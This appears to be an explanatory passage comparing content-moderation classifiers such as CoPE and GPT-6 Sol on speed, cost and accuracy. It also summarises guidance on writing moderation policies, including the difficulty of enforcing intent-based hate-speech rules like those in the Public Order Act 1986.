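The developers reported the times, which depend on the hardware and the length of the policy. CoPE is fast because it outputs a single token, 0 or 1, but it doesn't explain its classifications. It runs on one consumer graphics card. A large commercial model may still be the best choice for a researcher with a few thousand posts, since GPT-6 Sol beat CoPE on all four datasets in the independent test. Price matters more with millions of posts. On HateCheck, Jev came within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol at about 3% of the cost.

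Editing a policy is quick only if the new text is clear. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule applies when two conflict. OpenAI found that the model works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words, and that each additional policy in the prompt slightly lowers accuracy. The guide also recommends including four to six labeled examples near the line between allowed and prohibited content.

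CoPE's developers go further and exclude any rule that a reader can't apply from the text alone, such as one that depends on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. This rules out many real definitions of hate speech, including the parts of the *Public Order Act 1986* that require intent. A team could replace "intends to stir up hatred" with a list of phrases that call for violence or exclusion, which CoPE could apply, but the team would then be enforcing a different rule from the Act's.
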